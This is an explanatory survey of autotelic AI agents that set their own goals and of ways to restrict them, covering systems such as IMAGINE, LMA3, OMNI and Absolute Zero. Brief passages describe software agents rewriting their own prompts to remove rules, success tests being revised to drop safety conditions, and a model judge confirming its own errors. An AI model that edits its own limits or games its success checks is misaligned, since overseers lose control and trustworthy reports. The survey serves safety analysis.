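# Restricting and shaping the goals of agents that set their own goals

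## How an agent sets its own goals, and where limits can be placed

Most learning programs in artificial intelligence work on tasks that someone else has chosen. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, a designer writes a reward function, which is a rule that turns what happens into a number. The program then learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. A chess program, for example, receives reward for winning, and without that reward it would have nothing to learn.

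An autotelic agent is a program or robot that generates, selects and pursues its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposed the adjective, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end), and later papers still use its definitions. Much of the idea comes from developmental robotics, which models how children learn. A child alone with wooden blocks, for example, decides to build a tower, tries it, and can see without help whether the tower is standing. Many programs reward themselves for novel or surprising observations but are not autotelic, because they have no goal that they could reach or miss. The survey puts them in a separate family.

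An agent that follows instructions also falls outside the definition, however flexible it is. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) excludes such agents because they do not set their own goals. A robot may understand thousands of sentences but still depend on someone else for its goals. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines this distinction formally. An agent is extrinsic if the process that generates its goals lies outside it, and autotelic if that process lies fully inside it. It is teachable if other agents can influence the internal process, for example through demonstrations, descriptions or feedback.

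The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention, and it affects whether the agent counts as autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals. Agent57, a program for playing Atari games, picks a setting at the start of each episode that determines how much weight it gives to the game score relative to curiosity. Its developers never described this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues do, which makes Agent57 autotelic if the module that picks the setting counts as part of the agent. An autotelic agent can therefore have very little freedom. In the minimal case, the designer supplies the format of the goals, the range of valid ones and the test for success, and the agent only decides which to try next. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent with more freedom, a language model that reads a user's prompts and feedback but writes its own task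 in ordinary language.

### Why designers want limits

A robot that sets its own goals can learn skills that nobody thought to train, which is useful in a house or workshop whose contents the designer has never seen, but it also wastes practice. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, observe that such robots keep pursuing any experience that their internal signals mark as interesting, and end up with shallow skills that their users may not need. For example, a robot that spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 100 goals gives each goal 100 attempts. If its owner wants only five of those goals, 95% of the practice went to the others. Some of that practice will carry over, since grasping one object helps with grasping another, but it is hard to know in advance how much.

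Danger is the more obvious worry. A robot exploring three cubes on a laboratory table can do little harm, but one exploring a home might break fragile things, search a personal bag or enter a forbidden room. A goal such as searching the bag can conflict with what people value even if it damages nothing. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud and colleagues conclude that, in the extreme case, an agent that decides everything alone, with no regard for anyone's needs or for ethics, would be useless and perhaps dangerous.

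Limits, however, take away some of an agent's ability to find solutions that nobody could have specified. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that open-ended systems have this ability because they typically run without fixed objectives or constraints. It is also unclear how much any limit can achieve. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full agreement between an autonomous robot and human values is impossible both in theory and in practice, because somebody has to choose the values, any selection will leave some out or contain conflicts, values change, and no encoding captures all the exceptions. They conclude that designers should aim to keep the remaining risk limited, justified and open to revision. The argument applies most strongly to broad instructions such as "respect people's privacy". It applies less to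 limits that work without a theory of value, as a locked door does, and many of the limits below are closer to that kind.

### What a goal consists of

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). z_g is a compact representation of the goal, also called its embedding, which can be a set of coordinates, a compressed image, or a list of numbers computed from a sentence. R_g is the goal-achievement function, which the agent uses to check whether it has reached the goal and which therefore determines what it is rewarded for. In practice, one function usually serves for all goals and takes the representation as an input, written R_g(·) = R_G(· | z_g).

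For a robot that moves a block, z_g might be a target position. The agent extracts the block's current position, φ(s), from the world state s and computes its distance D from z_g. It gives itself a reward of 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε and 0 otherwise, where ε is a tolerance that the designer picks. If ε is 5 centimetres, a block that stops 4 centimetres short counts as delivered. When the goal is stated in words, the test is usually a classifier that labels the scene as meeting the goal or not.

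An agent's goal space is the set of goals it can represent. If a kitchen robot knows four verbs (grasp, wipe, move, heat) and five objects (cup, sponge, knife, plate, towel), and each of its goals applies one verb to one object, its goal space contains 4 × 5 = 20 goals.

Two robots can share all 20 sentences and still have different goals. If one robot's test for "wipe the plate" is that the sponge has touched the plate, and another's is that the camera finds no stain, they will learn different behaviour from the same sentence. Restricting the sentences therefore restricts the goals only to the extent that each test measures what its sentence describes.

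Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states of the world. A goal of this kind specifies an outcome but not how to reach it. Choosing the actions is left to a separate component, the goal-conditioned policy, which is the learned behaviour that takes a goal as input and acts to achieve it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), on how goals shape the way an agent represents the world, presents the idea in much the same terms. Goals can also cover a whole sequence of events, such as jumping twice, but Colas and colleagues found that the work they surveyed almost always used goals that the agent could check from a single state.

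### The learning loop

The agent runs through the same cycle again and again: generate, select, act, judge, learn.

Generating means producing candidate goals, and selecting means picking one to practise now. The goal generator may be a grammar that combines words, a sampler that draws points from a region, or a language model. Many programs generate and select in a single random draw, but the distinction is useful because a designer can change which goals the agent practises without changing the set of candidates.

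Selection matters because some goals are trivial, some are impossible, and some become reachable only after the agent has mastered others. A common method is to choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success on a goal. One scoring rule in the survey is v = (1 − SR) × LP, where SR is the success rate and LP is the absolute size of the recent change. Suppose the kitchen robot succeeds at "grasp the cup" 90% of the time and at "heat the plate" 40% of the time, and both rates recently changed by 0.1. The cup scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the plate 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the plate gets more practice. Because the rule uses the absolute change, forgetting a skill also raises its score. The formula has no term for whether anyone wants the skill, so it scores "grasp the knife" the same way as any other goal.

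The robot's policy then takes the current state and z_g and outputs one action after another until the episode ends, and the robot stores what happened. It applies the goal-achievement function to the stored record to compute its own reward, then adjusts the policy so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In the more autonomous designs, it also updates the representation of goals, the goal-achievement function and the rule for choosing goals.

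The learning step usually includes hindsight relabelling. If an agent tries to move the cup but pushes the plate instead, it relabels the record of that attempt as an example of moving the plate and learns from it. This speeds up learning a great deal, but it also lets the agent acquire skills for goals it never chose. If a designer stops the agent from choosing a goal but leaves that goal in the goal space, the agent can still learn to achieve it after reaching it by accident, unless the designer also blocks that goal during relabelling.

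### Five places for a limit

A designer can restrict or shape what the agent can represent, which goals its generator proposes, which proposals pass a filter, what earns reward, and which actions the agent can carry out.

Limits on representation are the most common in research, often for convenience. Colas and colleagues report that most systems draw their goals from a bounded space that an engineer defined in advance, such as positions inside the walls of a maze or block positions within a gripper's reach. In the kitchen, deleting "knife" from the vocabulary leaves 4 × 4 = 16 goals, and the sampler cannot produce any others. But deleting words cannot separate good combinations from bad ones. "Heat the towel" remains possible because the robot needs "heat" for the plate and "towel" for wiping up. Some agents learn their own goal representations from past experience, and the extent of that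 experience then determines the boundary.

A designer can influence which goals an agent proposes by changing how often each goal comes up. The designer can rewrite the sampler or let a social partner push the agent towards some goals. A social partner is a person or program that describes, proposes or comments on goals during learning. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud and colleagues name goal representations and goal sampling as the two things outsiders could influence to make an agent with its own goals useful.

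A filter checks each proposed goal before the agent pursues it. If it rejects "heat the towel", the kitchen robot has 15 goals left. A dry sponge can also burn, so "heat the sponge" is unsuitable too. If the filter accepts that goal, it has rejected one of two unsuitable goals, and its recall, the share of unsuitable proposals that it rejects, is 50%.

Existing filters often check goals for something other than harm. In *Habitats* (2026), Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama of Google DeepMind had language models write new objectives for simulated agents as short Python programs. Each program goes through a syntax check and a trial run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. If it fails, the language model gets up to three more attempts before the system drops the slot. These checks catch broken code, but a working program that rewarded something destructive would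 pass both. A large DeepMind project described in the survey by Colas and colleagues filtered goals by difficulty, keeping those at which the agent seldom scored high but was likely to beat a comparison policy that did badly.

Limits on reward change what the agent gains from a goal without changing the goal itself. The designer can add a bonus, subtract a penalty, or tighten the goal-achievement function so that fewer outcomes count as success.

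Limits on actions apply whatever the goal is. For a robot, they include a cap on speed or force, a joint that stays locked, or a part of the table that the arm cannot enter. Van Lier and colleagues recommend limiting which movements a robot can make where its shape would mislead people about what it can do, so that those nearby can anticipate its movements. The equivalent for software is a set of permissions that determine which files it can write, which accounts it can use, and how much it can spend.

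### Hard limits, shaping and lists

A hard limit makes something impossible for the agent, while shaping makes some goals or behaviours more likely or better rewarded without forbidding the others. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a form of shaping in simulation. They gave a robotic arm extra reward for approaching and lifting the objects relevant to a user's request, and started it near one of those objects. The arm could still reach and handle the other objects. It became much better with the relevant objects and somewhat worse at unrelated tasks.

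Sampling a goal less often works well when the problem is wasted practice, but it is a poor way to prevent an accident. Suppose the designer gives "heat the towel" a weight of 0.01 in the sampler and each of the other 15 goals a weight of 1. The robot will choose it with probability 0.01/15.01, or about seven times in 10,000 episodes, and heating a towel on a hob even once may cause an accident.

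Whether a limit is hard also depends on who can change it. In the fullest version of the loop, the agent itself updates the goal representation, the sampling rule and the goal-achievement function, so a restriction that exists only in those components can drift as the agent learns. A separate filter or a locked joint does not drift, provided the agent cannot edit it. That condition can fail for software agents. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* cites add-on skills for OpenClaw, an ecosystem of software agents, that let an agent rewrite its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user, so the agent could also change or remove a rule written in its prompts.

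*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for personal software agents, proposes a signed stack of goals topped by a safety constitution that nobody can alter. Lower layers may narrow the higher ones but never override them. When the owner has set no new goal, the agent may adopt its own only if the goal stays inside an approved envelope, adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, has a time or budget limit, and is reversible. A program can firmly enforce the rule against new permissions because the check is mechanical, but enforcing reversibility depends on a prediction that the agent or its checker can get wrong.

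Designers must also decide what happens to goals that nobody thought about. A list of permitted goals blocks them by default, whereas a list of forbidden goals allows them. Suppose somebody puts a glass on the kitchen table and the robot adds "glass" to its vocabulary, which creates four new goals, one for each verb. A permitted list blocks all four until someone adds them, including the harmless "wipe the glass". A forbidden list allows all four, including "heat the glass". The permitted list can therefore lose useful skills, but the forbidden list can let hazards through, which is a reason to prefer the permitted list where a single mistake could do serious harm.

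Neither list works well when goals are expressed in a richer language. A robot with 50 objects and four verbs has 200 simple goals, few enough for a person to review. Adding one construction, "put the A on the B", creates 50 × 49 = 2,450 more. *HERAKLES* (2025), a method for training agents on such spaces, treats this combinatorial growth as an obstacle to learning. It also makes supervision harder, which pushes designers from lists towards general rules and automatic judges.

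### Sentences, outcomes and means

Deleting "knife" and rejecting "heat the towel" restrict only the sentences the robot can use as goals. The knife is still on the table, and "move the cup" is still one of the 15 goals. Suppose the cup is behind the knife, and the robot finds that it can move the cup fastest by sweeping its arm across the table, which knocks the knife to the floor. Because the cup has moved, the goal-achievement function returns success, and the learning step makes the sweep more likely next time. The vocabulary and the filter both worked as intended, because the robot never stated a goal about the knife and the proposal that reached the filter was harmless.

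To limit outcomes, the designer changes the test so that the agent succeeds only if the cup has moved and the knife is where it was. A sweep that moves both no longer gets a reward. The new test protects the knife because somebody thought to include it, but the plate and the glass would each need their own clause.

The earlier deletion of the knife from the goal vocabulary was meant to stop the robot from seeking the knife, but it can also stop the robot from noticing that the knife fell. This happens if the test uses the same vocabulary as the goals, because the test then has no entry for the knife. A separate check with its own list of objects avoids the problem, but the designer has to build and maintain a second system.

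Even a complete test of the final state misses what happens on the way. The robot could pick up the knife, carry it past somebody's face and put it back where it was, and still satisfy every clause. Preventing this requires a limit on means, such as a cap on the speed of the arm, a gripper that will not close on a blade, or a 10-centimetre zone around the knife that the arm cannot enter. These limits apply to all 15 goals, including any that the designer misjudged as safe, but they can also block acceptable goals. If the cup stands 5 centimetres from the knife, the zone makes "move the cup" impossible, and a robot that selects its goals by learning progress will soon stop trying, as it does with any goal at which practice brings no improvement.

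## Goals built from language: IMAGINE, LMA3 and OMNI

A designer set the kitchen robot's 20 goals by fixing the verbs and objects in advance. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that starts without any words. It instead learns sentences from a partner who watches it and comments, then recombines them into goals that the partner has never mentioned.

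### A partner who describes

IMAGINE controls a hand in Playground, a simulated two-dimensional square. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Every object is red, blue or green. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only with water.

The social partner is a program that stands in for a parent. At the start of an episode, it receives the agent's chosen goal and puts the necessary objects in the scene. At the end, it lists true sentences about the result, such as "you grasp red cat". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red cat" to its known goals. Unlike the teacher in the Help Me Explore experiments, the partner never suggests what to try next, so it influences the agent mainly through what it mentions. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), which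 put similar agents in a text-based science simulation, also found that it matters how selective the partner's feedback is.

The same comments train the goal-achievement function. Each sentence from the partner is a positive example for the final scene, and each known goal that the partner left out is a negative one. One neural network turns the sentence into 100 numbers, and another scores each object in the scene against them. The function returns 1 if any object scores above 0.5. Because the same network scores every object, what it learns about "red" from cats carries over to doors. The function can therefore judge sentences that the partner has never used, which is necessary for imagined goals to be useful.

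### Swapping words

Suppose the partner has so far produced three sentences: "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree". The first two differ by one word, so IMAGINE marks "grasp" and "grow" as equivalent. It then substitutes equivalent words in the sentences it knows. "Grasp green tree" becomes a new sentence, "grow green tree", and IMAGINE adds it to a list of imagined goals. Once imagination is switched on, the agent picks from the known and imagined lists with equal probability.

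The idea comes from construction grammar, a theory in which children first imitate whole phrases and then notice which words can fill the same slot. The procedure does not depend on what the words mean. If the third sentence had been "grasp green lamp", the same swap would have produced the impossible goal "grow green lamp".

Playground has 256 achievable goals. The researchers held back 64 for testing, which left 192 for the partner to describe. The procedure generates 136 new sentences from those 192, and 56 of them are test goals. Colas and colleagues measure coverage, the share of test goals that the agent imagines, and precision, the share of imagined goals that are achievable. Coverage is 56/64, or 87.5%. Precision is 56/136, or 41%, by their counts, although they report 45%.

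None of the other 80 sentences describes a goal the agent can achieve. Twelve are ungrammatical, such as "grasp red blue thing". The remaining 68 are grammatical but describe goals that are impossible in Playground, and most of these involve growing furniture or supplies.

The procedure missed eight test goals, all of which contain the word "flower". The researchers had removed that word from everything the partner says, so the procedure could not produce it by swapping known words.

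### What imagination added

Averaged over ten training runs, agents that began imagining goals after 6,000 episodes succeeded on the test goals 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that never imagined any. IMAGINE succeeded 95% of the time on the partner's own sentences in new scenes.

Forty-four of the 64 test goals involve growing plants. The partner describes growing animals but never growing plants. When an agent without imagination receives a goal such as "grow green tree", it treats the tree like an animal and brings food or water equally often, so it can succeed at most half the time. An agent that has imagined the goal can practise it. Its goal-achievement function returns a reward only when the agent brings water, and the agent gradually shifts to water without any correction from the partner.

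This depends on how well the function judges unfamiliar sentences. In a separate test, its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.98 on the training sentences and 0.64 on the test sentences. The policy also has to generalise. When the researchers replaced it with one that processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object, test success was about 16% with or without imagination.

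Colas and colleagues measured exploration by counting how often the agents did something a person would see as purposeful, whether or not it was the current goal. Imagining goals raised the count for interactions related to the test goals, but also for futile ones, such as bringing water to a sofa, which they compare to a child trying to feed a doll. Pursuing an impossible goal like this only wastes time in Playground, but in a real house it could do damage, for example by ruining the sofa.

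The researchers also compared word swapping with four other ways of imagining goals:

| Imagination procedure | Success on test goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|
| Word swapping | Higher, on a par with the oracle |
| Word swapping with half the new goals removed at random | Higher |
| Word swapping with extra random sentences | No significant difference |
| Oracle that imagines exactly the 64 test goals | Higher |
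| Random strings of known words | No significant difference |

All five increased exploration of the test interactions, but the two that used random sentences reduced exploration of the interactions that the partner describes, because meaningless goals took up practice time. An agent can still benefit when more than half of the generated goals are impossible, as they were with plain word swapping, but the benefit disappears when many more are.

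### How firm a limit the vocabulary is

Leaving out a word blocks every goal that contains it, but the agent can still act on the object it names, as with the kitchen robot's knife. Flowers still appear in Playground's scenes, and the partner's sentences include "grasp any plant", so the agent can pick up a flower without having a goal that mentions one.

Removing individual sentences has even less effect. In the experiment that removed half of the imagined goals, the agent's success at growing plants did not differ significantly between the goals it had imagined and those it had not. It did better on both than without imagination, because practice on some plants had taught it to grow the others. A designer who deletes "grow red rose" but leaves "grow red tree" should therefore expect the agent to be able to grow roses if someone asks.

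Swapping words can also turn harmless goals into a dangerous one. If a partner watches the kitchen robot and says "heat the plate", "move the plate" and "move the towel", the agent learns from the first two sentences to treat "heat" and "move" as interchangeable, and can then turn the third into "heat the towel". Colas and colleagues suggest filtering imagined goals by training several goal-achievement functions and dropping the sentences for which they give different results. That might remove "grasp red blue thing", whose meaning is unclear, but "heat the towel" is clear enough that the functions would probably give the same result.

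The partner cannot object to a goal either, because it only describes what the agent has done. If the description leaves out a goal the agent knows, the agent learns that it failed to reach that goal, but it has no way to learn that it should not have tried. The partner may also be absent when the agent pursues an imagined goal. When the partner commented on only the first 10% of episodes, agents that imagined goals still did better on the test goals than agents without imagination that received comments throughout. The early comments supplied enough vocabulary for the agent to keep combining words into new goals and practising them.

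### LMA3: a language model takes over

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaced both the partner and the word swapping with ChatGPT. Its agent, LMA3, acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen. The agent can issue 143 commands, such as opening the fridge or slicing an apple, and each episode lasts 25 steps.

ChatGPT has three jobs. After each episode it reads the transcript and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved and the step at which it reached each one. This is the hindsight relabelling described earlier, except that a language model now makes up the labels. After 4,000 episodes it also starts to propose goals. It receives the previous transcript and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, writes a harder goal, and splits it into two to four sub-goals from that list. For example, it split the goal of serving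 fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair into frying the potato, cooking the apple and putting both on the chair. Its third job is to reread the transcript and judge whether the agent reached the goal, the sub-goals and each label.

The agent learns by storing the shortest sequence of commands that achieved each goal and replaying that sequence when the goal comes up again. This works because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode.

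For the test, the researchers wrote 69 goals by hand, such as "slice the red apple", and did not give them to the agent. After training, they searched its stored sequences with a hand-coded checker and found ones that achieved 98% of the goals on average. An agent trained directly on them reached 100%. Without the checker, LMA3 scored lower, because ChatGPT had often labelled other things in the same episodes. So the agent had stored ways to do things that its list of goals did not mention, and a person who reviewed only the list would have underestimated what it could do.

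LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, though many describe similar behaviour in different words. Colas and colleagues argue that IMAGINE's word swapping would have added nothing useful in this kitchen, because it would have produced either nonsense such as "open the parsley" or goals already among the 69. ChatGPT used words that appear nowhere in CookingWorld's text, and its goals included "wield the knife", "waste food" and tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer.

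With an open vocabulary, LMA3's goals were limited mainly by its environment. Nearly all the goals that ChatGPT composed from sub-goals were recipes, which the researchers attributed to how few things there are to do in CookingWorld. The prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced 11 simple example goals in the relabelling prompt with 11 more elaborate ones, the thousands of goals the agent found became far more varied, and more of them combined several actions. LMA3's prompt asked only for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals, but examples or written rules might similarly steer the model towards acceptable ones. The robot system AutoRT puts such rules in its prompts.

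### OMNI: which tasks would people find interesting?

Selecting goals by learning progress can trap an agent in endless variations of one task. A robot that has learned to set out three forks can make progress by learning to set out four, then five. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting, meaning roughly worthwhile and new. Given what the agent can already do, the model sorts the other tasks into interesting and boring.

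The system then multiplies each task's learning-progress weight by 1 if the task is interesting and by 0.001 if it is boring. With LP_i for the weight of task i and m_i for the multiplier, the chance of practising the task is

p_i = m_i · LP_i / Σ_j m_j · LP_j.

One of OMNI's tests used Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that repeated them in larger numbers, such as "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 tasks that they assumed the agent would always fail. If the interesting and boring tasks all had equal learning progress, the boring ones together would get 0.09/15.09 of the practice, or 0.6%.

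They ran a second test in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. A third test used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with infinitely many possible tasks. There, GPT-4 invented the tasks instead of sorting a list. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. The researchers counted a task as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

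| How the agent chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own classification instead of the language model's. The language model also recognised two other kinds of boring task: combinations of known tasks and the same task under another name. These results are good evidence that a language model can spot redundancy, but weaker evidence about human interest in general, because the researchers decided what counted as boring when they built the task lists.

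In Crafter, down-weighting the 90 boring tasks did little to keep the OMNI agent from learning them. It learned about 68 (its total minus the interesting tasks), while an agent that chose by learning progress alone, with no penalty on boring tasks, learned about 46. The boring tasks were close variations on the favoured ones, and an agent that gets better at collecting wood also gets better at collecting seven pieces of it. If the 90 tasks had been unacceptable instead of boring, OMNI's weighting would have left the agent able to do more of them than learning progress alone. An unacceptable task with little in common with the rest might stay unlearned, but many hazards are close variations on something useful, such as heating a towel instead of a plate.

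Later systems have extended both halves of OMNI's rule. *MAGELLAN* (2025) estimates learnability in very large sets of goals, where an agent cannot try each goal often enough to measure its progress. It uses the agent's own language model to predict progress from how goals relate in meaning, so progress on one goal informs the estimate for similar ones. An agent that used these predictions mastered every goal in a large set. In *HERAKLES*, the language model chooses sub-goals for a second, low-level policy to carry out, and may choose only goals that the agent has already mastered. Each new skill then becomes available as a step towards later goals.

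### Goals written as code

In AI2-THOR, GPT-4 named each task and wrote a sequence of conditions that the simulator could check. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) uses such programs as the goals themselves. A language model writes each goal as a reward function in code, guided by estimates of the goal's learnability and difficulty, and a single agent practises the goals on which it is making progress. In preliminary experiments, more of these goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, OMNI's direct successor.

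A program is easier to inspect than a neural network that classifies scenes, and it gives the same answer every time. But its test may not match the sentence, as with "wipe the plate". In AI2-THOR, for example, GPT-4 proposed the task of slicing a potato with a knife. The code checked that the potato was visible, then that the knife was visible, and finally that the potato was sliced. It did not check that the knife did the slicing, so someone who approved the sentence would have approved a stricter goal than the one the agent trained on.

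*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) generates the environment as well as the task. A language model describes a new task, then writes Python code for the simulated world, its physics, the reward and the conditions that end an episode. If the code does not compile, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. A second query then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. After training, another component checks whether the robot succeeded. Faldor and colleagues report that the system keeps proposing new tasks and can adjust their difficulty to the robot's progress.

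Python can express any computation, so the format imposes almost no restriction on goals. The firm limits are the simulator and the robot's actions. The researchers confined the code to one physics simulator, PyBullet, and gave the robot six actions: do nothing, move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, and jump. They describe the single simulator as a first step and hope that later versions will install and modify simulators or write new ones, which would remove the stronger of the two limits.

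*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) develops the approach further by splitting task generation into two queries. A model first describes a task in words, taking into account how well the agent is performing, and a second query turns the description into code. A filter would fit naturally between the two queries, because a person can read the description more easily than the program.

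In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), each skill is a Python program that contains a test for success and a list of the skills it depends on. A model proposes, implements and judges new skills, and a skill enters the archive only if the agent makes measurable progress on it. A separate process keeps revising the success tests and dependencies of skills already in the archive. If a reviewer approved "move the cup" with a test that also requires the knife to stay where it was, a later revision could drop that condition to make the skill easier to learn. The reviewer would therefore have to check the program again after every change.

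### Does human text keep goals acceptable?

People write mostly about things that people do, so a model trained on their writing should generate goals that make sense to people. LMA3 supports this. In its kitchen environment, ChatGPT generated goals such as roasting apples and tidying drawers, whereas swapping words would have produced goals such as opening the parsley. These examples do not show that such a model also keeps an agent's goals within acceptable bounds.

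These experiments measured how many goals the agents learned, how varied the goals were, and whether they included tasks that people had listed. None of them had people sort the goals into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Several raters could have done this for LMA3, for example with a random 500 of its 9,000 goal descriptions. If 1% of the full list were unacceptable, that would be 90 goals.

The examples in the papers suggest that human text only weakly limits the goals an agent sets. Wasting food is a familiar idea, and so much has been written about it partly because many people disapprove of it. The same is true of burglary, arson and reading other people's letters. People write about what they fear and forbid as well as what they want, so a model that has learned which activities are recognisably human has also learned to recognise the feared and forbidden ones.

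Asking for interesting goals may make matters worse, because breaking a rule is often more interesting than following it. It also pushes out useful goals that are dull. OMNI classed "collect 7 wood" as boring, but someone building a fence might need exactly seven pieces.

Whether a goal is harmful also depends on the setting. In OMNI's worked example, the agent could already locate an apple, a knife and a potato, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Its stated reasons concerned only what the agent could and could not yet do. The suggestions are reasonable for a simulated kitchen with nobody in it, but picking up the knife for practice would be a bad idea with a toddler on the floor, and GPT-4 could not have learned about the toddler from the prompt.

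Training on human text helps models avoid nonsensical goals, and it lets them express goals in words that people can read and object to. Chat models are also trained separately to refuse harmful requests, which may block some of the worst proposals. Neither LMA3 nor OMNI measured how much this refusal training contributes, and a model that refuses to help with arson might still propose "heat the towel".

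*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* points out that an agent's implementation or system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) always constrains the goals the agent sets itself, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". But a prompt that vague rules out very little, so a designer who wants acceptable goals has to ask for them and then check whether the model complied.

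### One model as proposer and judge

LMA3's second reading of each transcript is meant to catch labels that ChatGPT made up. To test this check, the researchers labelled 100 transcripts by hand and found 56 successes and 44 failures. ChatGPT misjudged about 9% of each group. The error rate is a rough estimate because ChatGPT accepted only about four failures as successes, and later models have long surpassed the 2023 model tested.

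LMA3's memory makes a false success more harmful than a false failure. The agent can later repeat a success that ChatGPT overlooks, but if ChatGPT mistakes a failure for a success, the agent stores the commands as a way to reach the goal. Because the agent keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, a wrong sequence of three commands will replace a correct one of six. The goal then counts as mastered and can become a sub-goal in later proposals, which carries the mistake into longer plans.

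Suppose an agent fails at a goal 20 times in a row, and each failure independently has a 9% chance of passing as a success. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91^20, or 85%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If ChatGPT takes "hide an object" to include putting an apple in an open drawer, it may apply that reading when labeling the episode, proposing the goal and judging the result, so that the second check confirms the first mistake. Asking again is unlikely to help, because the researchers set the judge to always give its most probable answer, and the same commands in the same kitchen produce the same transcript.

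The agent's own success rate would not reveal the problem. ChatGPT judged how well LMA3 had mastered the goals it discovered, so any goal that ChatGPT consistently misread would count as mastered. Only checks that did not depend on ChatGPT revealed the errors: the 100 hand-labelled transcripts and the hand-coded tests for the 69 goals. Such tests are practical for 69 goals but not for 9,000, many of which are as loosely worded as "tidy up the kitchen".

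Similarly, Zhang and colleagues expect that a generator trained to produce tasks that a model rates as interesting will find tasks that score well without being interesting, as tends to happen when a measure becomes a target. They propose correcting the model with human ratings collected throughout training. The same method could correct a model that judges acceptability, but the raters would have to be asked whether each goal is acceptable. They could truthfully say that "waste food" is an interesting goal and that the agent achieved it, even if they thought the agent shouldn't pursue it.

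## Self-set problems confined to short programs: Absolute Zero

In LMA3, one language model both proposed the goals and judged the results. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to propose goals, but it uses a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, to judge the results. To make this possible, it restricts the model to setting itself problems that consist of a short program, an input and an output.

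"Zero" refers to the number of training problems people supply. The model had learned from a vast amount of human text and code before this training. The researchers gave it one starting example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they say it could have started without any.

### Three kinds of problem

One model plays two roles, proposer and solver. A problem is a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input and o = p(i) is the output. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to work out the rest.

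| Problem type | The solver sees | The solver supplies | The solver succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Its answer equals the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | The program turns that input into the output |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, and a short message | A program | Its program reproduces the pairs, including the hidden half |

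Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9. In deduction, the solver gets the program and the 3 and must answer 9. In abduction, it gets the program and the 9 and may answer 3 or −3, because both work. In induction, it might get two examples, 1 giving 1 and 3 giving 9, and must write a program that also turns a hidden input, 5, into 25. The hidden pairs prevent the solver from passing with a list of memorised answers.

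For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The interpreter computes the output, so the proposer cannot supply a wrong answer. The proposer's prompt contains six earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one. For induction, the proposer receives a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a message to help the solver.

### What a proposal must pass

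Each new program must pass three checks. It must run without an error and return something. It must not use any forbidden modules, which are ready-made libraries of code. And it must give the same output when the interpreter runs it twice, so that there is a fixed result to compare with the solver's answer.

Running a program twice is a rough test of consistency. A program that returns a different output one time in ten would still pass 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The module list excludes most such programs by banning Python's random-number and clock modules.

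The list of forbidden modules is a weaker defence against damage. Zhao and colleagues give shutil, which can delete whole folders, as an example of a forbidden module, but their printed list of 15 entries omits it. A program can also overwrite a file with Python's built-in "open" function, which requires no module. The proposer's prompt forbids reading or writing files, but none of the three checks tests for this. In the published description, the program also runs before the module check. If the software follows that order, a harmful program could act before the check rejected it. The researchers recommend that others use a dedicated service for safer code execution.

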